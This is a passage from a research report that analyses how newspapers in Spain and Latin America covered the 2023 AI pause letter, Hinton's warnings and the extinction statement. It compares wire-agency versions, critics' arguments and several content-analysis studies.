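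Apart from its first sentence, the report only relays its source material. It is less informative than the Financial Times report in El Cronista, which at least mentioned critics.

### Why the builders of AI were signing

The criticism came on 3 June, when Jordi Pérez Colomé of the technology section asked why the people who had pushed AI forward were now signing warnings about it. *Why are the people who pushed for artificial intelligence now signing so...* (Pérez Colomé, 2023) gave the fullest account of the hype and distraction arguments of any of these El País articles, and then included the signers' responses.

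He noticed that the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, and concluded that they did not want to pause their research. He also reported that some of the statement's signatures came from an email the Future of Life Institute sent on 19 May to people who had signed the pause letter. The institute asked them to "join Hinton, Bengio and Amodei" because it was essential to "normalize and legitimize" debate about the most serious risks. The statement was therefore partly the same campaign as the pause letter, though organizers of any open letter have to ask for signatures.

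His evidence for a smokescreen is mostly about OpenAI. A few days before the statement, Altman and two colleagues had published an essay saying that the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that the systems to worry about were much more powerful ones still to come. During the same weeks, Altman said in London that OpenAI might withdraw ChatGPT from Europe if the EU over-regulated it, but he took the threat back within days. One EU proposal would have made companies disclose the copyrighted material they trained on. Pérez Colomé offered as "one possible explanation" that companies like OpenAI would rather have politicians discuss a future catastrophe than pass laws that restrict them now.

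Jake Browning, a philosopher of AI at New York University, suggested a second motive. In his view, if politicians think AI is incomprehensible, they will need experts from the companies to help them regulate it, and Altman will be involved in writing the rules. Browning thought the EU was a threat to the companies because it ignored the hype and asked ordinary questions about privacy, copyright, monopoly and honest marketing.

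This explains OpenAI's behavior rather well, since its leaders had said publicly which rules they preferred. It doesn't explain Hinton, who had just given up his job. Any plan to head off the European law failed, though that doesn't prove there wasn't one. The EU adopted the law in 2024, and it requires companies that make general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

Two other critics in the article objected to the people giving the warnings. Gebru asked where they had been when she and others warned of real damage and suffered for it. She compared the campaign to a coordinated cyberattack meant to distract. Émile Torres, who studies theories of human extinction, said people were looking at AI rather than AI companies, which let the companies do as they liked. Torres's point is more useful because it could be true whatever the signers intended.

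The case that the warnings came too early rests on Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and did not sign. He wrote that it was premature to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe until somebody had a basic design for "even dog-level AI". Pérez Colomé questioned the interests of the signers but did not mention that LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. Hinton had already given the obvious reply in Pascual's interview, that it is no use waiting until AI is cleverer than we are. Altman also thought in 2023 that a large leap would take ideas nobody yet had, and said that a system that couldn't add to scientific knowledge could not be a superintelligence. AI has since added to scientific knowledge, for example by supplying the idea behind the 2026 proof of Erdős's conjecture. That doesn't make it superintelligent, but the argument that safety discussions are premature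 is weaker now than it was in 2023.

Pérez Colomé then asked ten academics why they had signed and quoted eight of them, from universities in Britain, Spain, Sweden and Serbia. Some cited the speed of progress, and others said that nobody understands how the largest systems work. Edoardo Gallo, an economist at Cambridge, was pretty sure that the chance of AI causing human extinction within 100 years was very low but not zero. Pérez Colomé illustrated this reasoning by saying that nobody would pull the trigger of a gun with three bullets in its 100-round magazine. The comparison makes the choice too easy, because three percent is much higher than "very low" and a person gains nothing by firing the gun, whereas companies and governments expect to gain a great deal from AI.

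Helena Matute, a psychologist at the University of Deusto in Bilbao, didn't see why some people felt entitled to decide which risks others could regulate. Michael Osborne of Oxford said he was highlighting existential threats because he wanted more control over a technology in the hands of a few opaque companies, the exact opposite of the motive critics suspected. His aim was close to that of Torres.

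Some of the skepticism was the journalist's own, and he called the manifestos exaggerated and complained of "sudden bombast". But he also warned readers not to dismiss the possibility that the signers meant what they said, and he ended the article with their views. The article has minor errors, such as placing Gebru at Stanford when she ran her own institute. The larger limitation for readers in Bogotá or Lima was that it covered only European politics. The law in question was the EU's, and nobody discussed what the warnings might mean for countries that don't build the largest models and aren't covered by EU regulation.

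### What researchers counted in the Spanish press

Three studies measure how Spanish newspapers wrote about AI in this period. *El tecnopesimismo en la prensa escrita española en el debate público*, by González-Arias and López-García (2024), examines one month of ethical debate, starting five months after ChatGPT's release. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, by García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026), tracks statements about risk over a year. Ortega Garrido's chapter in *IA, educación y medios de comunicación* (2024), edited by Almazán-López, Cabanés-Cacho and Bumbury, studies the vocabulary of El País alone.

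| | González-Arias and López-García | García-Orosa and colleagues | Ortega Garrido |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 23 April to 23 May 2023 | December 2022 to November 2023 | November 2022 to November 2023 |
| Material | 912 articles, 12 papers | 2,705 texts, six digital papers | 40 texts on ChatGPT |
| Share from El País | 36 articles | 255 texts | All |
| What they counted | 344 passages on ethics | 547 statements naming who or what is at risk | Words far more common than in general Spanish |
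| Main result | Destruction of humanity and the need for ethical standards lead, with 11.5% each | Risks to civilization and humanity 27.7%, to individuals 26.5% | More negative keywords than positive ones |

All three studies cover Spain, so they are not evidence about Latin America, even though González-Arias works at a Chilean university and an Argentine journal published the first study. They also do not show that Spanish coverage was more pessimistic than Argentine coverage. Sandoval found more hopes than fears in Argentina, but he collected his articles before the warnings and counted different things.

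The two larger studies use categories too broad to show that extinction topped the Spanish agenda, although their results seem to show this. González-Arias and López-García's first example of "destruction of humanity" is a scientist's fear that visiting Chinese colleagues might be spies. García-Orosa and colleagues include espionage and disinformation campaigns among the risks to civilization. The first study also selected passages that software had tagged as about ethics. People mostly raise ethics when they see a problem, so this selection made a pessimistic result likely.

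García-Orosa and colleagues found their statements by searching for the word "riesgo" (risk). In Pascual's interview with Hinton, the two talk about "peligros" (dangers) and never use "riesgo", so El País's most substantial article on Hinton's warnings would have added nothing to the total. The study's results for El Confidencial are also impossible, because they list 111 passages containing the word but 282 in which it refers to AI. The totals include both figures.

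The monthly counts are still informative if read with the dates in mind. Statements about risks to civilization and humanity numbered 25 in April, 31 in May and 42 in November, when Britain held its AI Safety Summit. The researchers connect the May figure with the extinction statement, but newspapers had only two days that month to cover it after its release on 30 May. Hinton's warnings and Altman's Senate testimony probably account for more of the figure. The pause letter reached newspapers only on 29 March, so its effect should show up mainly in April, when statements about all kinds of risk reached 80, the highest monthly total before November. The number of El País texts mentioning AI followed a similar curve, rising from 15 in March to 38 in May and falling to 12 in July.

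Both larger studies also found the hype, distraction and futility arguments in Spanish papers. González-Arias and López-García quote someone in La Razón who said that a pause would never happen because Google feared Facebook and the United States feared China. Bianchi had made the same argument to Estadão. García-Orosa and colleagues found a suggestion that Musk had signed the pause letter to buy time for his new company. They also found Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute reversing the distraction argument. He thought a quarrel between people worried about fairness and people worried about extinction benefited companies by helping them avoid regulation.

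García-Orosa and colleagues say that some company representatives could be promoting existential risks out of self-interest. They base this on newspapers having printed the suspicion, which shows that it circulated in Spain but not that it was correct. Pérez Colomé's article is one of their main examples. When they describe the debate, they quote his smokescreen theory, Torres and LeCun, but none of the academics who answered them.

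Similar caution applies to Ortega Garrido's negative keywords. He defines a keyword as a word that appears much more often in his chosen texts than in a huge general collection of Spanish. His list includes "catastrophist", "apocalyptic" and "doomsayer" alongside "disinformation" and "bias". But people rarely call themselves catastrophists, and writers who use such words for others are distancing themselves from the alarm. One El País columnist in his collection, for example, used "apocalyptic" for those who see only dangers in AI and contrasted them with utopians who see only opportunities. The words are also rare. In about 40,000 words, "apocalyptic" occurs four times and "superintelligence" twice, compared with 20 times for "cybersecurity" and 31 for "algorithm".

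## Agency stories and technology writers elsewhere in Spanish-speaking Latin America

Unlike El País, most news sites in Latin America had no reporter who could question Hinton directly, and their readers learned of the warnings from stories that Reuters, AP or AFP journalists had written in other countries.

An agency's reporters update a story during the day, adding some quotations and dropping others. A Spanish desk translates it and often shortens it, and an editor at the local outlet may then cut it again and write a new headline. Any of these edits can remove a critic from the story. Nobody seems to have counted which versions outlets in the region published, so the only way to see the effect is to compare individual articles with the agencies' English originals.

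### Reuters at Latina

The Peruvian television channel Latina put Reuters' *Elon Musk y otros piden una pausa en la inteligencia artificial* on its website. The headline translates the English one almost literally, with "risks to society" in quotation marks.

Latina gave a better account of who had signed the pause letter than Folha did. The article names Bengio and Russell, and notes that the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company had not signed. It also quotes the question about nonhuman minds, but the Spanish version, in which the machines might surpass people "in number, intelligence, obsolescence and replacement", makes little sense. The only comment on the letter comes from Gary Marcus of New York University, a signatory who thought it imperfect but right in spirit.

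Reuters had also interviewed people who objected. One English version, *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023), quotes Johanna Björklund of Umeå University in Sweden, who said such statements were "meant to raise hype". She saw no need for a pause and wanted researchers to be more open about how they worked. The Jamaican site Our Today ran a Reuters version under the same headline that omits her and quotes James Grimmelmann of Cornell University. He called it "deeply hypocritical" of Musk to sign, given how hard Tesla had fought against accountability for its self-driving software. Tesla had recalled more than 362,000 cars the month before.

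Latina's text includes neither critic. It otherwise follows the Jamaican version closely, so somebody at Latina or at Reuters' Spanish desk may have cut Grimmelmann. But it has Marcus saying that the systems can cause serious harm, a remark missing from both English versions, so the translators may have worked from another version that never included the critics.

Leaving out Grimmelmann matters less than it seems, because he thought a pause was a good idea and objected to Musk and to the letter's vagueness. Björklund made the hype argument, and without her nobody in the article doubts the danger.

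Latina's article says the Musk Foundation was the main source of the Future of Life Institute's money, which could make a reader suspicious, but this is an overstatement. Reuters corrected its follow-up story of 31 March to call the foundation a major donor, not the primary one, and *Grok This*, on the technology blog Pixel Envy, quotes the 29 March story with the same corrected wording. Latina's page is marked as updated in July 2024 but still has the old claim.

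Critics of the letter mostly appeared in separate stories a day or two later. The Star's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023) ran in Malaysia on 31 March. NDTV published the same text in India, which included Gebru's complaint that the signers had cited her paper for the opposite of what it said. An outlet that ran only the first-day story would have missed these objections, even if it printed that story in full.

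### AP at OnCuba

OnCuba News, a privately owned site about Cuba, rewrote an AP story on Hinton, crediting the agency and keeping the critics' views. This was a different story from the AP explainer in La Voz del Interior.

The AP story, in the version The Christian Science Monitor ran as *Heed the warning signs?*, opens with the somewhat ironic remark that sounding alarms about AI had become "a popular pastime" for people as different as Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger. OnCuba's writer dropped this and began with Hinton's warning, so the rewritten article starts more solemnly than the original.

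OnCuba's writer kept AP's explanation that researchers disagreed about whether the main dangers lay in the future or the present, and AP's description of the future ones as hypothetical. The writer also kept quotes from two American critics. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, wanted a conversation about a future without exploitation. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute asked whose needs people were putting at the center of the discussion, and said that AI was already making inequality worse. The Monitor's version ends with Yann LeCun's optimism, while OnCuba's writer moved LeCun up and ended with Myers West. The Cuban version therefore leans further than the American one towards the view that Hinton's warnings distract from present harms, though neither woman says so outright.

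OnCuba's article also wrongly says Hinton told AP that he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business. He had said this to MIT Technology Review, and AP reported that he had declined further comment. OnCuba omitted the date of Nelson's interview, which was from the month before, so readers could have taken her remarks as a response to Hinton. The article also calls Hinton American, though he was born in Britain and works in Canada.

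### The creator of ChatGPT at Primicias

The Ecuadorian news site Primicias covered the extinction statement under the headline "Creador del ChatGPT dice que la inteligencia artificial es un riesgo" ("Creator of ChatGPT says that artificial intelligence is a risk"). More than 350 people had signed the statement, but the headline refers to only one of them, Sam Altman. He ran the company that made the chatbot but did not build it himself. The word "extinction" first appears in the subheading, in quotation marks. The headline therefore describes the danger rather mildly, while it dramatizes Altman's role.

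Readers could take this headline as a cause for alarm or as hype, depending on whether they think the warning went against Altman's interests. People tend to believe an admission that seems to hurt the speaker, so some might think that if even the inventor is worried, the danger must be real. Others might notice that nobody gained more than Altman from a public belief that ChatGPT was powerful.

The warning does not seem to have done him much harm. He was touring the world to meet national leaders at the time, and his company could accept most of the regulation he was asking for. This makes it less plausible that he was confessing reluctantly, though a convenient warning can still be true. The headline also leaves out the signers' main reply to such suspicions, which was that most of them were academics.

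Primicias named no agency as the source of the text, but the opening closely follows AFP's story. Boyle (2023) wrote that story from Paris, and the full English text, *AI poses ‘extinction’ risk, say experts*, shows how much is missing in Ecuador:

| | AFP in English | Primicias |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | "Dozens of specialists", with Altman and Hinton named | "Dozens of specialists", with only Altman named |
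| The danger | The statement gave no details; experts fear losing control of superintelligent machines | An algorithm could take over the energy supply or defense |
| Criticism of the March letter | Widespread complaints of exaggeration; Emily Bender said it was "dripping with AI hype" | None |
| Criticism of AI companies | They keep their training data secret, and it may be racist or sexist | They invest billions while saying they are afraid |
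| Altman's own words | "No gas mask is going to help you"; the latest model is "surprisingly non-biased" | None |

Bender was talking about the pause letter, so even Boyle cited no critic of the extinction statement itself, though he did tell readers that respectable researchers thought such warnings overblown. El Cronista in Argentina printed a similar point because it appeared in the Financial Times report the paper translated. Primicias used "critics of artificial intelligence" only for people who fear that an algorithm will seize control, so a reader in Quito would not have learned from it that other critics thought such fears overblown.

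Primicias says that experts in the sector invest and attract billions of dollars in AI while publicly declaring themselves intimidated by its possibilities, a sentence that goes further than anything in the English text. Either AFP's Spanish desk or somebody at Primicias wrote it. The sentence points to a contradiction without accusing anyone of a motive, and it is unfair to the professors who signed, but it is the only place where the narration leans towards the hype reading. The narration does not support an alarm reading in the strict sense, since the writer attributes the talk of extinction and takeover to other people.

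Goudarzi (2023) addressed this contradiction the same day in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asking why the makers of the technology release it and keep improving it if they are so afraid of it. She wrote that AI is not a tsunami and that people can put the brakes on it. The usual answer to her question is competition, as Bianchi had told Estadão, but Primicias gave its readers neither the question nor the answer.

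The translation also distorted the statement. The Center for AI Safety said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but in Primicias' version artificial intelligence itself should be "a global priority alongside other risks". Read literally, that could be a call to invest in AI, though the opening sentence makes the intended meaning clear enough.

### What Primicias made of the earlier warnings

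Two months earlier, Primicias had published its own explainer on the pause letter, *Cinco amenazas de la inteligencia artificial para las personas*. The headline presents five threats to people as fact, which makes this an alarmed reading of the letter. The threats are fairly ordinary: too little testing, fake news, the replacement of workers, a lack of regulation, and companies that care more about profit than research.

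The writer made this list partly by changing what the letter said. The article puts the letter's question about nonhuman minds that might replace humanity under the heading on workers. It turns the letter's demand that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions into a complaint about who decides to replace staff inside a company. The fifth threat is mostly the writer's addition, because the letter criticizes a reckless race between labs but never mentions profit. The article also says that OpenAI took a few months to get from the first version of its model to the fourth, but it actually took nearly five years.

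These changes matter more than the absence of a critic to anyone deciding whether to worry about AI. Someone who read only this article would have thought that Steve Wozniak and 3,000 others wanted to stop AI because of fake photos and layoffs. Those are good reasons for regulation, but the criticism that the letter distracted from present harms would have puzzled this reader, because the letter already seemed to be about those harms.

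Primicias' *Por qué renunció el 'padrino' de la inteligencia artificial de Google* opens by saying that AI "keeps gaining adversaries", an odd description of Hinton, and includes nobody who disagrees with him. But it reports his denial that he had left Google in order to criticize it, which several larger newspapers omitted. It also gives a local example of the fake images he feared, a recent picture that recreated an old eruption of Cotopaxi, a volcano near Quito. Ecuadorian readers would have had good reason to care about a false picture of that volcano, and the example explains Hinton's immediate worry better than most of the agency texts do.

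### The same wording in several countries

A report in La Verdad de Monagas, a regional Venezuelan newspaper, is so similar to MercoPress' *Pause AI development* (2023), an English-language report from Montevideo, that both almost certainly come from one agency text. Both include the same three questions from the letter, about propaganda, jobs and the loss of control. Both also quote Altman saying he was "a little afraid" of how people might use his creation, but neither mentions that he had not signed the letter, so readers could easily have assumed he supported it.

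According to the Venezuelan version, the signers wanted a pause in AI research, with no mention that they meant only systems more powerful than GPT-4. MercoPress kept this condition and added that AI could revolutionize the world. Neither report includes a quote from a critic. A week after the first reports, El Mercurio de Antofagasta (2023), in northern Chile, ran an agency text about the letter.

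In Mexico, the Querétaro newspaper Plaza de Armas reported the extinction statement without citing any critics, and wrongly dated the launch of ChatGPT to November 2023, six months in the future. Like El País, it slightly distorted the statement by calling the risk of extinction "comparable" to that of pandemics or nuclear war. The only hint of critical distance is a remark that the March letter had an apocalyptic tone.

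These articles show that the texts circulated widely. They can't show that editors in the region preferred uncritical versions, because some published the skeptics' objections in full. Radiónica, a Colombian public radio station, ran *¿La inteligencia artificial podría acabar con la humanidad?*, a second AFP text by the same reporter, Boyle. It describes how machines might end humanity and includes experts' objections.

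The objections vary in quality. Kerstin Dautenhahn, a roboticist at the University of Waterloo, thought AI was unlikely to give machines greater powers of reasoning or a desire to kill everyone. Later progress in AI has made the first of those claims look wrong. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin accepted that AI might help somebody spread a poison such as anthrax faster, but called this a horrible weapon and not an existential threat. She was probably right about anthrax, which hardly ever passes from person to person, but the scenario in the article began with new viruses, which can spread that way.

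Boyle also mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines, had apologized for an old racist message. This damages Bostrom's reputation but doesn't affect the argument. But the text also makes chatbots sound more dangerous than the evidence allowed. It says language models like GPT-3 are extremely good at inventing chemical agents, citing an experiment that produced 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. The scientists had used a specialized drug-discovery program, not a language model.

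### Silvia Ribeiro's case in La Jornada

Technology reporters at the big dailies in Bogotá and Mexico City very likely covered the warnings too, but an activist made the fullest argument found from these countries that the warnings were hype and a distraction. Silvia Ribeiro (not the Ribeiro who studied Folha and O Globo) is a researcher at ETC Group, which monitors new technologies. Her column appeared in the Mexican newspaper La Jornada on 3 June 2023, and the Colombian site Sur republished it as *Inteligencia artificial y cotorreo*. "Cotorreo" means chatter and comes from a word for a parrot.

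She started with the pause letter's six-month deadline, finding it laughable that anyone could solve the problem in that time if AI really threatened humanity's existence. She thought the signers had two other aims. One was to slow down OpenAI, in which Musk had invested before leaving, and she joked that the version he was now developing would presumably not be an existential problem. The other was to draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing.

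In the rest of the column, she explained why she thought the future danger was imaginary. Following Emily Bender, she argued that language models predict which words usually go together and mix them so that the result looks original. She compared them to a parrot that can repeat a tango without understanding it. She wrote that the models learn from sources such as Wikipedia, where women are at most 15% of contributors, and so reproduce the prejudices of the people who wrote the text. She added that training them takes a great deal of energy, and that companies pay workers in Africa and Asia miserable wages to remove the violent material that the programs cannot recognize.

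Ribeiro's suspicion of Musk had some basis, since he had registered his new company, X.AI, two weeks before the date on the letter. But Mollman reported that Musk admitted he had expected the letter to fail, which would make it a poor way to stop a competitor. He could have made up that expectation afterwards, or wanted only the publicity. The larger problem is that Ribeiro published four days after the extinction statement and referred to weeks of such messages from technology magnates. A plot to slow OpenAI cannot explain why OpenAI's own chief executive signed the statement, and it doesn't explain why Bengio or Hinton did.

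The deadline argument rests on a misreading of the letter, which called for at least six months to agree on safety rules and did not promise that every problem would be solved by then. Her emissions figure is also doubtful. She wrote that training one system releases at least 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but this was an estimate for one unusually wasteful procedure, and Google engineers later calculated that it was far too high. The same engineers estimated that training GPT-3 released about 550 tonnes, so she was not exaggerating about the largest models.

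Her case against the danger relies mostly on the parrot comparison, which is also the part that later progress has weakened most. A system that supplies a missing idea for a mathematical proof is doing more than a parrot repeating a tango, whether or not it understands the proof. Machines might also do great damage without understanding anything. Her complaints about prejudice, energy and wages don't depend on the comparison, and would be just as serious if Hinton were right.

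### Complaints about who got to speak

On 8 May, the activists and researchers who had complained about media profiles of Hinton addressed newspapers directly in Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023). The 16 signers included Paola Ricaurte of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, the Venezuelan digital-rights researcher Marianne Díaz Hernández, and Joana Varon of the Brazilian organization Coding Rights.

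The signers were angry about an answer Hinton had given CNN. Asked about earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru, he said that their concerns were not as "existential" as his. The signers replied that the risk is already existential for a refugee who loses the right to asylum, or a person whom a biased program cuts off from financial services. Hinton, however, meant human extinction. Their point about injustice is good, but it gives no reason to think extinction is unlikely.

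The signers also complained that technology executives and their publicity departments had defined the coverage for too long, and asked journalists to find other sources. The agency texts support them, at least on geography: none of the articles at Latina, OnCuba, Primicias, La Verdad de Monagas, MercoPress or Plaza de Armas quotes anyone who worked in Latin America. The two critics in OnCuba's article were women who studied present harms, as the signers would have wanted, but both were in the United States.

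Journalists in the region were meanwhile reporting on AI's present harms for their own reasons. *Latin America* (Botero Castro, López Molina and Sanabria Restrepo, 2023), published in the regional magazine Distintas Latitudes on 26 May, between Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement, covered the hidden workers behind AI in the region. A week later, Ribeiro told her Mexican readers about such work only in Africa and Asia. The critics wanted newspapers to print articles like the one in Distintas Latitudes, though reporting on present harms does not in itself imply that warnings about future risks are a distraction.

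Researchers in the region had also issued the Montevideo Declaration, which came out of a Latin American AI conference in Uruguay in March 2023 and had the backing of more than 100 specialists. It asked governments and companies to put AI at the service of people, take account of the region's particular problems, and assess the risks before using it. Massare, a sympathetic journalist, presented it in El Dipló as partly a reply to the pause letter. It can't have been, because the Argentine digital-rights group Fundación Vía Libre (2023) reported on the declaration on 14 March, eight days before the date on the letter.

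A policy essay from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center later that year advised Latin American governments to match their response to the region's real risks rather than react to "hype and fear".

### A count from Peru

*La inteligencia artificial en el entorno mediático* (Yucra-Mamani, Aragón-Cruz and Torres-Cruz, 2024), a content analysis from a university in Puno, gives figures for Peru. It classifies 302 digital articles about AI from January to June 2023, a period that includes all three warnings. It records whether each article was for AI, against it or neutral, and then its more specific frame, such as benefits or concern.

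Their main result, that 53% of the articles were favorable, is not really about Peru. Almost two-thirds of the sample came from CNN en Español, Euronews and El País. The Peruvian outlets look different when separated out:

| Outlet | Articles | For | Against | Neutral | Concern frame | Benefit frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Comercio | 27 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| La República | 55 | 26 | 24 | 5 | 21 | 16 |
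| TV Perú | 15 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Pachamama Radio and Sin Fronteras (Puno) | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| All Peruvian outlets | 103 | 65 | 27 | 11 | 24 | 40 |
| CNN en Español, Euronews and El País | 199 | 95 | 66 | 38 | 54 | 65 |

Peruvian coverage was more favorable to AI than that of the international outlets, at 63% compared with 48%. But in this sample La República published 24 of the 27 hostile articles and 21 of the 24 that expressed concern, and it ran nearly as many articles against AI as for it. El Comercio published almost nothing unfavorable.

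Yucra-Mamani and colleagues mention articles on possible human extinction and on the "godfather" of AI as examples of concern, and say that most of their examples came from La República and Euronews. They don't count how many articles dealt with the three warnings. Their category of concerned articles also includes those about lost jobs, and might include some that reported a fear the writer didn't share.

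The classification is uncertain. The researchers chose the articles by convenience, not at random. Five experts rated how suitable the categories were, and the specific frames scored only 0.59 on a scale from zero to one. A separate reliability test gave 0.40, which the researchers call moderate but many would call poor. They report no check of whether two readers would put the same article in the same category. The gap between El Comercio and La República is large enough that it would remain even if many articles were misclassified, but a lopsided choice of articles could also have produced it.

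## The Chilean press

Researchers have collected far more Chilean newspaper articles about AI than Brazilian, Argentine or Peruvian ones, but they did not count how many were about the three warnings. A short search found only one Chilean newspaper report on any of the warnings, although the main papers in Santiago very probably covered them. Most of the evidence comes from four content analyses of AI coverage in general, one of which covers only articles published before the pause letter.

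### The pause letter in Antofagasta

The only report is the agency text that El Mercurio de Antofagasta ran on 5 April 2023. The paper belongs to the same group as El Mercurio, the conservative daily in Santiago. Its article describes the letter's request correctly and lists Bengio and Russell first among the signers, whereas Folha and El Cronista had left both out of their first reports. It also mentions Carles Sierra, a signer who ran an AI institute in Spain, so the agency may have written the text for readers in Spain.

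The article opens with the question of why more than 5,500 experts wanted a pause now, though anyone could sign the letter, so some signatories may not have been experts. The writer answers that the pace of the technology is worrying and that people need to rethink it, without attributing this opinion to anyone. Under a strict rule, that makes the article a mild alarm reading, though the writer may only have meant to sum up the letter.

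No Chilean researcher's reaction to any of the three warnings was found. Around the same time, however, the science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, called back the specialists who had worked on the country's 2021 AI policy to consult them about AI, according to the Chilean news site Mediabanco. They included Álvaro Soto, director of the National Center for Artificial Intelligence. The article is undated, but Etcheverry took office in March 2023, and the article mentions that some countries had already responded to AI with regulation.

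The meeting was about the consequences of tools like ChatGPT in Chile. Etcheverry said that knowledge is the way to deal with fear. That is sensible advice for people whose idea of AI comes from films, but it suits Hinton less well, because he became afraid after decades of studying the technology.

### Fear and enthusiasm before 2023

Valderrama and Tironi asked whether Chilean newspapers spread fear or enthusiasm about AI, and whether the papers merely copied their criticism from richer countries. Their study appears in *Percepción*, the chapter on public opinion in the 2023 Latin American AI Index (ILIA, its Spanish abbreviation). The same chapter reports that digital news across the region was more often favorable to AI than hostile.

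Researchers searched a commercial news archive for articles from 2008 to 2022 in El Mercurio, La Tercera, the tabloid La Cuarta and the business daily Diario Financiero. The first search returned 4,021 articles. Some were about the Chinese artist Ai Weiwei or a Chilean political movement with the initials IA, the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence. Removing these and other irrelevant texts left 2,622. Until 2020 the archive held only El Mercurio, so the results for earlier years reflect only that paper's coverage.

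The last articles in the study are from three months before the pause letter, so it shows the coverage Chilean readers were used to but not whether criticism rose around the warnings. Valderrama and Tironi used two programs to find groups of words that tend to occur together, read selected articles closely, and counted terms connected with particular criticisms of AI.

They found the papers mostly enthusiastic. The criticisms that did appear were, from most to least common:

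- Invasion of privacy and weak protection of personal data.
- Environmental harm, though most of these mentions were of climate change, which the papers usually presented as a problem AI could help solve.
- Manipulation and disinformation, mainly on social media.
- Discrimination against women.

The papers said little about racial discrimination, insecure work or the secrecy of AI systems, and published no investigative reporting on biased algorithms. Valderrama and Tironi took their list of criticisms partly from a framework by Joana Varon and Paz Peña. Varon later signed the open letter to newspapers criticizing the attention given to Hinton. The list therefore covers the present harms that critics of the warnings cared about, but has no category for machines escaping control or causing extinction.

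Fear of machines also appears elsewhere in the ILIA study, in a group of articles about robots. French researchers had already divided press criticism of AI into fear of autonomous machines in the distant future and complaints about today's biased algorithms, which is roughly the division behind the distraction argument. Valderrama and Tironi saw a similar division in Chile, where articles about data and algorithms dealt with systems already in use, such as rainfall forecasts, while those about robots dealt with whether machines would surpass people.

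Several headlines flatly denied that machines would surpass humans. One said robots never would, and another said artificial intelligence would never surpass or control human intelligence. Some of these articles directly criticized catastrophic views of AI. Chilean papers were therefore publishing rebuttals of the idea behind Hinton's warnings before he gave them. The rebuttals don't fit the distraction reading, because they denied the danger itself.

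There is no direct answer to the question about copying. The thinkers whom the newspapers interviewed and reviewed on AI were mostly foreign men, such as Byung-Chul Han and Yuval Noah Harari (Harari later signed the pause letter). But many of the articles on privacy, the most common criticism, were about Chile's lack of an independent authority to protect personal data, so this kind of criticism could use foreign ideas and still have a local purpose.

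### Two accounts of 2023

In *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism*, Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues (2025) extended the study to the end of 2023, which covers all three warnings. They used slightly different search terms and analysed 6,784 articles from the same four newspapers. Coverage grew sharply in 2023, and they thought ChatGPT was the likely reason.

The researchers also found more criticism. Mentions of disinformation and manipulation jumped in 2023, and the secrecy of AI systems got somewhat more attention. The peak they single out came in July, when the government was setting up a commission on disinformation. They don't connect any rise with the pause letter, Hinton or the extinction statement.

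This is weak evidence that the warnings had no effect. The researchers' list, like the earlier one, has no category for extinction, so a long article on the extinction statement would be counted only if it also mentioned something like ethics or fake news. The rise in criticism is also uncertain, because if the researchers counted mentions without adjusting for the growth in coverage, the total would have risen even if the average article was no more critical than before.

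They describe the mix of topics as surprisingly stable since 2015. Their program sorted the vocabulary into 30 topics, and each accounted for between 2.8% and 3.9% of the material, close to the 3.3% an equal split would give. A model in which all topics are about the same size is unlikely to show a change lasting nine weeks. The differences between topics are clearer when each article is assigned to its most likely topic. By that measure, nearly half the articles were about technology or business, and about a tenth were about the arts and humanities.

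The arts pages were among the more critical sections. They carried reviews of plays and novels about AI, including *Maniac* by the Chilean writer Benjamín Labatut. The researchers found most of the other serious criticism in articles about philosophy and law.

"Hype" in their title refers to newspapers promoting AI, not to newspapers accusing the people giving warnings of promoting it. For example, reporters asked ChatGPT who Chile's best footballers were, or had an image generator show Chilean cities in 2100, then published the results as news. Several outlets put words like "devastating" in the headlines. The researchers call this "generative journalism" and criticize reporters for testing whether the machine got it right without asking how it worked or whose values it reflected.

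In *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*, Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues (2026) concluded instead that coverage moved from concern to optimism after ChatGPT. They studied 1,466 articles with artificial intelligence in the headline from six news sites, including La Tercera, Bio Bio Chile and El Mercurio's site Emol. They compared articles published before January 2023 with those published from then until October 2024, using one program to sort each set into topics and another to count words associated with emotions such as fear, joy and trust.

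The three largest topics in each period were:

| | Before 2023 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | AI and human identity: more joy and surprise | Generative AI and uncertain knowledge: more sadness and anger |
| Second | New laws for AI's risks: more fear and trust | Faster medical advances: more joy |
| Third | Workers replaced by AI: more fear and trust | Progress without mention of risks: more trust |

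The emotions are relative to the other topics in the same period. "From concern to optimism" is too simple a description of these results. Going by the second and third rows, the press became more cheerful, but the largest topic, in the first row, was joyful before 2023 and gloomy afterwards. That gloomy topic and the one on medicine together made up 77% of the later articles.

The emotional scores may also be a poor measure of attitudes to AI. The gloomy topic includes articles about AI predicting enormous earthquakes, which would contain frightening words even if the writer admired the prediction. Bucchi and colleagues similarly attribute the anger and disgust in the medical articles to the diseases. Their list of emotional words was also machine-translated from English, and nobody had tested it on Chilean Spanish.

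None of the large topics is about the three warnings. If the table includes articles about them, they are most likely in the gloomy topic, which also contains reports that Italy and Samsung had banned ChatGPT. Italy's ban came two days after the first reports of the pause letter, and many papers reported Samsung's ban and Hinton's departure on the same day. The researchers say that coverage before ChatGPT paid attention to "existential risks", by which they mean lost jobs, regulation and human identity, not extinction.

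They attribute the disagreement with the earlier study to their choice of articles. They included more outlets and required AI to be in the headline, while Valderrama Barragán and colleagues accepted any article containing words such as "algorithm". Both studies could also be right, since newspapers can mention disinformation more often while publishing even more articles about new medicines.

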